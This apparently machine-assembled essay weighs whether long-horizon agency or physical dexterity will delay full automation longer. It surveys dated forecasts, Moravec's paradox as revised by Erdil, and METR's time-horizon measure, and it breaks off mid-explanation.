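# Long-horizon agency or physical dexterity: which will hold back full automation longer?

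## What is disputed, and what forecasters have predicted

Full automation is the point at which machines can do every paid task as well as people can, at no greater cost. Many forecasters think artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually make this possible, but they disagree about when, and about which human skill machines will match last. The two main candidates are completing a long digital project reliably and with good judgment, and handling objects in the physical world.

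The timing of full automation depends on whichever skill machines master later, and that skill also determines which jobs people keep in the meantime. People will keep manual jobs longest if machines learn to run projects long before they can mend a pipe, and jobs that carry months of responsibility if robots become dexterous first. The order therefore matters to governments planning retraining and to teenagers choosing a trade.

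### The two skills

A binding constraint is the missing skill that still keeps people necessary once machines have the other skills. It depends on the order in which machines acquire skills, which is easy to confuse with how bad they are at each one now. Robots could be very clumsy this year and dexterity might still not be the binding constraint, provided that robot hands improve faster than machine judgment.

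Long-horizon agency means pursuing a goal through many dependent steps, over hours to months, while noticing and repairing mistakes and judging what people want and permit. Running a software project depends mostly on this ability. Suppose a hospital wants to replace its appointment system. Someone has to find out what the clerks really do with the old one and split the job into pieces. If they discover in week six that a choice from week two was wrong, they have to redo everything that depends on it. They also have to understand that a test must never run on real patients' records, even though nobody wrote that down. They can do all of this through a keyboard, with little physical dexterity.

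Dexterity means sensing, grasping and manipulating varied objects at human speed and reliability, in places that nobody prepared for a robot. Plumbing repairs need mostly this. The thinking in a routine repair may take a minute: the joint under the sink leaks, so the washer needs replacing. The rest of the hour goes on reaching past the waste pipe in a cupboard full of bottles, loosening a corroded nut by feel, and sensing whether the new thread has caught. (Plumbers also diagnose strange faults and calm down customers, hence "mostly".)

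Home care for a frail person needs a lot of physical dexterity and long-horizon agency. The carer lifts, washes and dresses someone who might fall. Over the months, the carer also notices that the person is eating less, remembers which pill the doctor changed, and decides when to ring the family. A machine with only one of these skills could help with the job but couldn't take it over.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, also treats agency and dexterity separately when it measures AI against people. Its AI Capability Indicators, still in a trial version, rate machines on nine scales, including one for manipulation and one for robotic intelligence. Agency has no scale of its own because the abilities it requires are spread across the scales for problem solving, for metacognition and critical thinking, and for several other abilities. This is one reason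 people find it harder to say how far machines have come in agency than in dexterity.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Ege Erdil, 2025) cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. By subtraction, a machine that could do all remote work, meaning work a person can do entirely through a computer, would still leave jobs with about 54% of wages at least partly out of reach. This split is crude, because office jobs include physical tasks and physical jobs include paperwork, but it shows that automating all remote work would fall far short of full automation.

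### Three finish lines

People who give dates for automation often have different events in mind. They may mean capability, when a machine can do the task at all; cost, when it can do the task as cheaply as a person; or adoption, when employers and households widely use it. Full automation, as defined above, refers to the cost event.

A robot ability can take many years to go from a laboratory demonstration to an affordable product. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of whose companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, gives separate dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* for a robot that can get around just about any US home, with its steps and clutter. He had predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The first and last of these dates are nine years apart.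 Reviewing the list in the summer of 2026, Brooks said both product dates were "in real danger" because nobody had yet demonstrated the ability in a laboratory.

For digital tasks, the delay between software being able to do the work and doing it cheaply may be growing. Software usually becomes far cheaper than people soon after it can do a task. Many forecasters assume this will continue, but Erdil doubts it. He notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about a thousand times faster at translation. In April 2025 he put the advantage at less than tenfold on tasks where the system must act for itself, as OpenAI's Deep Research tool does when it searches the web and writes a report. If that pattern holds, the last digital tasks to be automated could be ones that machines can do competently for years before they are cheap enough to use.

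Adoption is slower again, at least on past form. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), complains that people jump between research, hype, deployment at scale and the reshaping of an economy as if these ran on one clock. By his reckoning a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, hardware longer, and technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over fifty years of continuous deployment. His best example is from his own life. He sat through a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 he took a driverless taxi in San Francisco from a company with licences for only about 4,000 vehicles there. (It dropped him at the wrong place.)

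One of Brooks's readers objected that such cycles are getting shorter, and he replied that everybody always thinks this time is different. Neither argument settles the question. Brooks picked his cases, and an AI system that runs on computers people already own can spread more easily than a car. But robots have to be manufactured, which is a reason for any forecast of adoption to put physical work last. A forecaster could expect programming to be automated before plumbing purely because robots take time to build, while believing that a laboratory will solve dexterity before long-horizon agency.

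### The possible answers

The simplest answer is that physical dexterity will hold back full automation longer. Digital work is already in a form that computers can read, and copying a program costs almost nothing. A robot needs motors, sensors and repairs, and it has to handle each kitchen or crawl space as it is. On this view, building sites will still employ many people for years after software companies have cut almost all their staff.

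The case that long-horizon agency will hold back full automation longer is stronger than most people expect. Much physical work consists of short motions, and steady engineering might produce a robot hand good enough for most of them. Responsibility for a six-month project is harder to divide into short pieces, since one early misjudgment can spoil everything after it, and a job isn't fully automated if a person must continuously check the machine's work. Many manual jobs also require agency, so a shortage of it would delay their automation too. Writers usually explain the clumsiness of robots with Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Erdil uses it to explain why the ability to act independently over a long task will come slowly and cost a lot.

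Long-horizon agency and physical dexterity might also be solved at about the same time. The lack of a single ability, such as learning from one's own mistakes on the job, might be holding back both, in which case developing it would solve both.

Finally, the question could be badly posed. Jobs like home care mix the two skills so thoroughly that there may be no good way to say which one is holding back automation. The ranking can also change with the threshold chosen, as the example of plumbers and programmers shows. Other obstacles, such as licensing law or patients who insist on a human nurse, could outlast both. These matter for adoption but not for full automation as defined here, which depends on what machines can do and at what price.

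### Dated forecasts

None of the dated forecasts below explicitly ranks the two skills. Forecasters tend to give a date for the skill they know about, and readers infer the ranking themselves.

In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of its happening within ten. Remote jobs worldwide pay perhaps $20 trillion a year, so he asks when the AI industry might earn that much. Extending the revenue growth of the chipmaker Nvidia at a constant rate gives seven or eight years. He thinks growth will slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. Letting the growth rate drop by about 30% with each doubling brings him to a multi-decade forecast. Because the industry would earn $20 trillion only once employers were buying AI,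 this method forecasts a later point than when AI could do the work at a competitive cost.

Erdil checks the date against the supply of computing hardware. He estimates that a human brain performs around 10^15 operations a second, and assumes that machines will at first need at least as much computing power as the workers they replace. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in twenty years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. By my calculation, that is about 1/2,000 of the total for eight billion brains on his estimate. The comparison depends mostly on the assumption about brains, which Erdil grants is only a default, since AI might prove more or less efficient than a brain.

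Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models for controlling robots. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he was reluctant to name a year for a robot that runs a household. He preferred to discuss when robots would start doing something useful enough to learn from real customers, which he hoped was one or two years off. When Patel pressed him on the household robot, he gave five years as "a good median".

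In that exchange, Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work, but Levine did not endorse the claim. Asked what share of physical labour robots might do in five years, Levine said he didn't understand enough of that work to give a percentage. He also described a household robot whose owner explains once when dinner should be ready and which day is laundry day, and which then carries on "for six months, a year". That job requires long-horizon agency as much as dexterity. His date of about 2030 is therefore a forecast for both skills together in at least one demanding setting, not for dexterity alone.

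Brooks is far more pessimistic in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published the same month. He puts the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. He calls it fantasy that they will do people's manual jobs just as well and for less money at any time "within decades". *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) repeats a forecast he first made in March 2025, that deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Some of the disagreement is about the robots' form, but the rest is substantive. Brooks is criticising humanoids and expects robots of many other forms to take on specialised jobs, while Levine's robots already fold laundry with simple grippers. Both men also have a stake in the answer. Levine's company pitches the optimistic view to investors, and Brooks's company builds wheeled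 warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for the same money.

The philosopher Toby Ord collects several forecasts for AI that does mainly mental work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Patel's median is 2032 for AI that learns white-collar work on the job as readily as a person does. Ord's is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His main point is that these distributions are wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from three to a hundred years away. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier, bringing the two closer together.

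Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, but covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so it could be met without robots that can do manual work such as changing a tap.

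In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", but they didn't give a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time, yet the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. That is a reason to be wary of small differences between forecast dates.

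The last two rows of the table come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts and the site combines them.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Nearest finish line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045; 30% by 2035 | Cost, shading into adoption |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | Capability |
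| Patel, in Forethought | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Median 2032 | Capability |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | Capability, with some effects |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Capability |
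| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Cost |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | Cost |
| Levine, speaking to Patel, September 2025 | A robot runs a household on its own | Median 2030 | Capability |
| Brooks, September 2025 | First profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | After 2035 | Cost |
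| Brooks, restated January 2026 | Deployable robot dexterity still far below human hands | Beyond 2036 | Capability |
| Brooks, reviewed summer 2026 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest; by 2040, he hopes | Adoption |
| Metaculus, latest | "Weakly general AI" | Median September 2027 | Capability |
| Metaculus, latest | "First general AI system" | Median November 2030 | Capability |

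Pairing different forecasters from this table can produce almost any ranking. Kokotajlo's 2030 for cognitive work and Brooks's "beyond 2036" for hands put dexterity last by at least six years. Erdil's 2045 for remote work and Levine's 2030 for the household robot put agency last by about fifteen. Patel's 2032 and Levine's 2030 are close enough to call a tie. These comparisons are mine, not the forecasters', and they mostly reflect which forecasters are optimistic about which skill. A fair ranking needs the same people to predict when both skills will reach the same standard, and Metaculus comes closest to offering that.

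### What the Metaculus gap can and can't tell

Of the two Metaculus questions, only the harder one includes a physical test, so the gap between their dates might reflect how much time forecasters think the physical part will add. In July 2026 the medians were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, a little over four years apart. The latest medians, 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, are about three years and two months apart.

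A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), posed the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four tests, which all take place on a screen and must all be passed by a single AI system. The first is a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize contest. The system must also score at least 90% on questions that take everyday knowledge to understand, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

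The harder question also has four tests. The only physical one is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The others are a broad academic exam, a set of programming problems that the system must solve on the first attempt 90% of the time, and a tougher Turing test. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, describes the Turing test as a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine.

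Part of the gap between the two dates is unrelated to physical dexterity, so the gap overstates the delay due to the physical test. A forecaster who thinks the model car task is easy and the two-hour interrogation is hard would still put the second date well after the first.

But it understates how hard dexterity is, probably by more. Building a model car from a kit is fiddly, but the parts are known, the instructions are written down and the table can be tidy. The criteria don't require the robot to match a person's speed or cost, or to succeed on ninety-nine kits out of a hundred. A single demonstration is enough, and a credible statement from the developer can settle the question without a public one. A plumber, by contrast, works in a different cupboard on every call and has to get nearly every job right.

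Subtracting one median date from the other also doesn't give the median forecast of the gap between them, and the groups of forecasters who answered the two questions overlap but aren't identical. The middle half of the forecasts runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general system. Considerable probability lies where the two ranges overlap.

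The gap is also unstable. At the end of October 2025 the medians were 17 October 2027 on Anthony's question and June 2033 on the harder one, about five years and eight months apart. By 20 June 2026 the easier question's median had moved to June 2028, and it has since returned almost exactly to its date of the previous autumn. Over the same period the harder question's median moved about two and a half years earlier. Forecasters may have become more hopeful about robots, or about a machine's chances in the long Turing test, but the published dates don't show which. Metaculus could find out by asking the same people for two dates for the harder question, one with the model car and one without.

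## What Moravec's paradox predicts about the order of automation

The dated forecasts don't settle which of the two skills will take longer to automate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks that extrapolating from AI's current abilities and rate of improvement works for tasks that machines already do at some basic level but fails for tasks they can't do at all. One of his examples is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. It left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

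Machines still can't run a year-long project on their own or repair the pipes in an unfamiliar home. Erdil prefers to estimate how intrinsically hard such tasks are, using the human brain as a guide. Moravec's paradox is the best-known attempt to do this.

### Moravec's claim

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard and perhaps impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. His *The Universal Robot* (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford had run into this difficulty in the early 1970s, when they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

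Moravec also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and roughly a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He used the digits of pi to show how bad people are at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. A computer calculated more than a billion in 1989.

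Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving well, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. They don't notice because they judge a task's difficulty by how few people can do it, so proving a theorem seems harder than crossing a crowded room.

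The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* points out that people now use the paradox to mean two different things. Moravec himself was probably claiming that reasoning needs little computing power, while perception and movement need an enormous amount. The popular version says that every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, which is far easier to refute.

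In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. By his count, the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second.

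In the same paper, Moravec pictured the order in which he expected tasks to be automated as a slowly flooding landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years, or by the late 2040s. He did not place running a long project anywhere in the landscape.

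### Erdil's version

A skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, revises the argument to account for such cases and acknowledges that the result is speculative.

Erdil first compares the information in the brain with the information in the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, which would hold 100 terabytes at one byte each. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, a good part of which we share with plants. By my calculation, the connections would need 250,000 times as much space as the genome has. So DNA can't specify the strength of each connection. It has room only for the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some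 basic instincts, and a person has to learn the rest from experience.

Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience "encoded" in the sensory and motor parts of the brain, as if people inherited their ancestors' practice at climbing. On Erdil's account, evolution's role was closer to that of the engineers who design a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, and choose how to train it, and each child's brain is then trained separately.

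Each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation, so a brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. (Moravec's estimate from the retina falls at the bottom of this range.) The first thirty years or so of life last about a billion seconds, so that run takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations to cover everything a person has learned by then.

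AI developers have already used that much computation. Erdil dates the first training runs above 10^24 operations to about early 2023. By the end of 2024 he judged that the leading systems used more computation than a brain, both in training and in operation, and learned from far more data. Nvidia's H100 chip has about the raw processing power of one brain. By my arithmetic, 20,000 of them running at full capacity would match a billion seconds of brain computation in about 14 hours.

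If machines have more computation and more data and still can't do much of what people do, the brain must have better methods of learning, at least for some skills. Its methods can't be better for every skill, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them. Erdil expects the brain's best methods to serve skills that are both evolutionarily old and valuable. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even a trait as useful as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. Value matters because selection improves a skill only if the improvement helps an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating better than the rest of its species can understand.

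More data can make up for worse methods. AI developers could train language models on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, and language is also recent by evolutionary standards. Erdil is therefore not surprised that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an old and valuable ability must be hard to copy. It assumes that natural selection kept finding better designs the whole time. If a good way of controlling a hand is simple, and evolution found it early, another hundred million years would have added little. Erdil admits this. His reason for thinking that evolution kept improving these abilities is that AI still performs poorly on some of the tasks, which is uncomfortably close to the fact he is trying to explain.

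The argument also gives an order without dates. Erdil did estimate when human-level AI as a whole might arrive. He assumed that finding learning methods as good as the brain's would take somewhere between the computation AI developers have already used, 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45 operations, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely to be enough, and the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then added that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can compensate for worse methods with more computation. The estimate covers all human skills together, so it doesn't show whether agency or dexterity will be automated last.

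Nobody can measure directly how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it. Strong selection leaves people nearly alike. No one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, suggests that evolution has hardly improved the skill and that AI should match it early. The paradox may surprise people because they judge difficulty by this gap. Chess therefore looks harder to them than speech, and speech harder than controlling their muscles, but Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

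The proxy works better for picking up a cup than for skilled trades. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, but some surgeons and violinists remain far better than others after the same number of years of practice. Taken literally, the proxy would place surgery among the first skills to be automated, but Erdil places it among the last.

### The predicted order and its record

Erdil expected early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, the creation of novels, music and digital art, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He left teachers and pharmacists out of the later group because their work, though done in person, requires little manual dexterity.

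Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended this list to the whole US labour market. He had AI models score 19,000 work tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on four properties: how much people vary at the task, how much data exists, how much of the know-how is unwritten, and how far the brain's methods outperform AI's. Management, science and engineering scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. The index correlates at 0.72 with a well-known earlier index, which Schaal takes as support. But the earlier index also rests on people and a language model judging descriptions of tasks, so the agreement shows that the judgments are consistent but can't show that they are right.

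The early half of Erdil's list has held up well so far. In mathematics, where he thought a shortage of good data was the only obstacle, AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, take those results as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. AI also completes increasingly long programming tasks. Programs now produce pictures and songs in seconds, though it would be a stretch to say that they have automated novel writing. Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without taking their jobs, but that prediction is vague enough that it would be hard to get wrong. AI has not yet automated the work of plumbers, mechanics or surgeons.

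This record deserves only modest credit. By December 2024 language models were already good at code and improving quickly at mathematics, so the early half of the list partly described a trend that was already visible. The late half could have been proved wrong in under two years only if robots had improved extremely fast.

Moravec's landscape is a better test because it is 28 years old. He put chess and theorem proving below hand-eye coordination, and that order has held up. He also put social interaction on the highest peaks, next to hand-eye coordination, but machines now hold fluent conversations. His schedule for robots was much too optimistic. He expected a first generation of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 that could climb stairs, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In the summer of 2026, Brooks was still waiting for a laboratory to show a robot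 that could get around almost any US home.

Driverless taxis complicate the prediction. Driving depends on perception and movement, yet machines now drive paying passengers while companies still employ people to run their projects. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, without handling any objects. Seeing may turn out to be much easier to automate than handling things, even though the paradox treats both as hard.

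### Which side agency falls on

Erdil has given reasons for both answers. In December 2024 he described large-scale management as a very new skill that people are particularly bad at, with massive differences between the best managers and the rest. Much of management is running long projects, so this is a reason to expect long-horizon agency early. Four months later he cited Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect AI to be slow and expensive at acting on its own.

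The April argument depends on the shrinking speed advantage of machines over people, which falls from billions of times in arithmetic to about 1,000 in translation and under ten when machines must act for themselves. Erdil thinks this advantage is enormous on tasks for which the brain is badly designed and shrinks on tasks the brain does well. The immediate cause of agents' smaller advantage is that they have to generate a lot of intermediate text before each action. He also points out that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for every H100 or equivalent chip in use. Such a chip has about the raw power of a brain, and $10,000 is roughly the world's yearly economic output per person.

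A small advantage can also mean that machines have only just learned to do something. Moravec judged computers and people to be about equal at chess in 1991, and a computer beat the world champion six years later. The near-equality showed only that machines were then overtaking people at chess, not that evolution had prepared the brain for it. Engineers have also had decades to speed up arithmetic and very little time to speed up agents, so the ratio for agents should grow even if Erdil is right about the brain. The figure of less than ten dates from April 2025, and he offers only three points on the curve, none for manual work.

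Erdil's tests of age and value can also be applied to agency itself, much of which looks very old. A wolf following a herd has to keep to its goal for hours, notice when its approach has failed and try another, and wolves that were bad at this starved. Social animals also had to work out what others wanted and would tolerate. If the brain has excellent methods for all this, an office project that seems modern may depend on abilities as old as grasping. Moravec made a similar point in *Mind Children*, where he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

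Office projects arguably require a kind of agency that is new in evolutionary terms. Our early ancestors didn't keep budgets, track forty dependent tasks or wait eleven months to learn whether a decision had been right. Moravec thought modern work was out of step with the instincts people formed as hunter-gatherers, and he observed that people have kept up by dividing labour and keeping written records. Project managers rely on such records because hardly anyone can remember a year's work. A computer program can use the same files and calendars, and it will check them reliably.

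Judging what people want is a useful check on Moravec's paradox because it is an evolutionarily old and valuable skill that researchers have tested in machines. *CogToM* (2026) tests models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or perceive. On most of its tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. On the perception tasks, the experts agreed every time and the models scored below 30%. Apart from perception, machines have done better at this social skill than its age would suggest, probably because people constantly write about one another's motives. Doing well on test questions is still easier than noticing, in the sixth week of a project, that a client has stopped replying.

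The table breaks agency into parts and applies Erdil's criteria to each. The entries are my own judgments, and a biologist might dispute several.

| Skill | Old? | Did natural selection favour it strongly? | Does AI have far more data than a person? | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | No | No | Partly | Early |
| Writing software | No | No | Yes | Early |
| Planning a project over months | No | No | No | Middle |
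| Judging what people want | Yes | Yes, in social animals | Yes, in writing | Middle |
| Keeping to a goal and noticing mistakes | Yes | Yes | No | Late |
| Handling varied objects | Yes | Yes | No | Late |

Dexterity falls on the late side by every criterion. The skills that make up long-horizon agency are spread across the table, but a machine needs all of them to run a project alone. If noticing its own mistakes is as hard as handling objects, agency will come as late as dexterity.

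Moravec's paradox still gives weak reason to expect dexterity to hold back full automation longer, because office work offers substitutes for the skills that evolved long ago in animals. Automatic tests catch many programming errors, and a program can consult a written plan to return to its goal. A robot tightening a nut under a sink has no such record and has to sense whether the thread has caught. Good evidence from trends should be enough to overturn this expectation.

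### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A test would involve measuring how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then plotting the results. He objects that AI researchers have in effect chosen the sample by what interests them. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture or playing tic-tac-toe. They also mostly avoid tasks that seem hard for both, such as picking hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, because they make no progress on them. That leaves tasks that are easy only for people, like playing soccer, and tasks that are easy only for machines, like searching the web. A plot of those will show the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

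Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as the 1970s block-stacking planner STRIPS, worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or science requires common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for AI. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that could be easy for AI. He suspects the real limits are more ordinary, such as a shortage of feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments.

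Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. Believers in the paradox cited it as a standard case until machines became dramatically better at recognising objects around 2012. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had lacked the use of graphics chips to run them. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so it is a mistake to feel safe because robots are clumsy.

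The complaint about sampling weakens Erdil's version less than it weakens the slogan. He rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated, and thinks the priorities of natural selection hide a correlation between them. His ranking depends on age, value and data, which anyone could also score for neglected tasks such as tic-tac-toe and picking hit songs. These tasks also matter less to the question of full automation. Machines can already do the ones that are easy for both people and machines, and they only need to match people's poor performance on the ones that are hard for both.

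Vision is harder for Erdil's theory to explain. He could reply that the internet supplied AI with more labelled photographs than any child sees, so data made up for worse methods. But he could give the same explanation after the fact for any skill that machines master, and someone may yet collect as much data for robot hands. His theory implies that dexterity needs more data or better methods than mathematics did, but it can't predict how soon engineers will supply them.

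Narayanan wrote that building AI able to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was still very much an unsolved problem. That claim has held up less well for mathematics, where AI has since improved a lot. This fits his explanation about feedback quite well, because a computer can check a formal proof, while nobody can check a legal strategy until the case is over.

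Researchers have since run partial tests, though not to settle this argument. Wang and colleagues gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They estimated relative difficulty from how long people took to answer correctly and how much reasoning text the models produced. Within a single type, the puzzles that were harder for people were mostly harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all five types, the correlations turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

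The same 100 puzzles can support or contradict the paradox, depending on whether one compares types of task or tasks within a type. The negative result rests on only five types, and replacing one or two might well change it. It does happen to match Moravec's picture, with calculation at one end and spatial navigation at the other.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks, which are much closer to long-horizon agency. A task counted as hard for the agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available marks on it. That was true of 76.3% of the tasks that people were expected to find hard, 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Human difficulty is therefore a fair guide to machine difficulty in this kind of work, contrary to the slogan version of Moravec's paradox. But nearly half of the easy tasks were also hard for the agents, largely because of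 what they had to perceive and respond to on the screen, so perception causes trouble even in work that requires no physical dexterity.

A fair test would draw its tasks from a list compiled without AI in mind, such as O\*NET, and weight each task by the hours people spend on it. The sample should also include work that machines took over long ago, such as adding up ledgers by hand, because a list of current jobs leaves out many of AI's easiest successes. It would need month-long projects too, even though they are expensive to test, because short tasks leave out most of what makes agency hard. Researchers would measure human difficulty by timing people, counting their errors and recording how much training they needed. Biologists who hadn't seen any AI results would score how old and how valuable the underlying skills are. The researchers would then publish their predicted order of automation,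 wait, and report the results both within and between types of work.

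## How to read the length of digital tasks that AI can complete

The best-known trend that could outweigh Moravec's paradox comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

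The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can manage, though people often mistake it for how long the system can run unattended. A system with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR gets its numbers

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. A long task must consist of steps that depend on one another, as in debugging a complicated system where every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

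METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the time a tester took while checking the task for faults.

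Next, the AI system attempts every task several times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Each attempt has a limit on time and on how much text the system can generate. METR now launches six runs per task, or about 1,000 in all. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight runs per task for the original work.

METR plots the system's success rate on each task against the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two covers the same distance as going from eight to sixteen. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the points:

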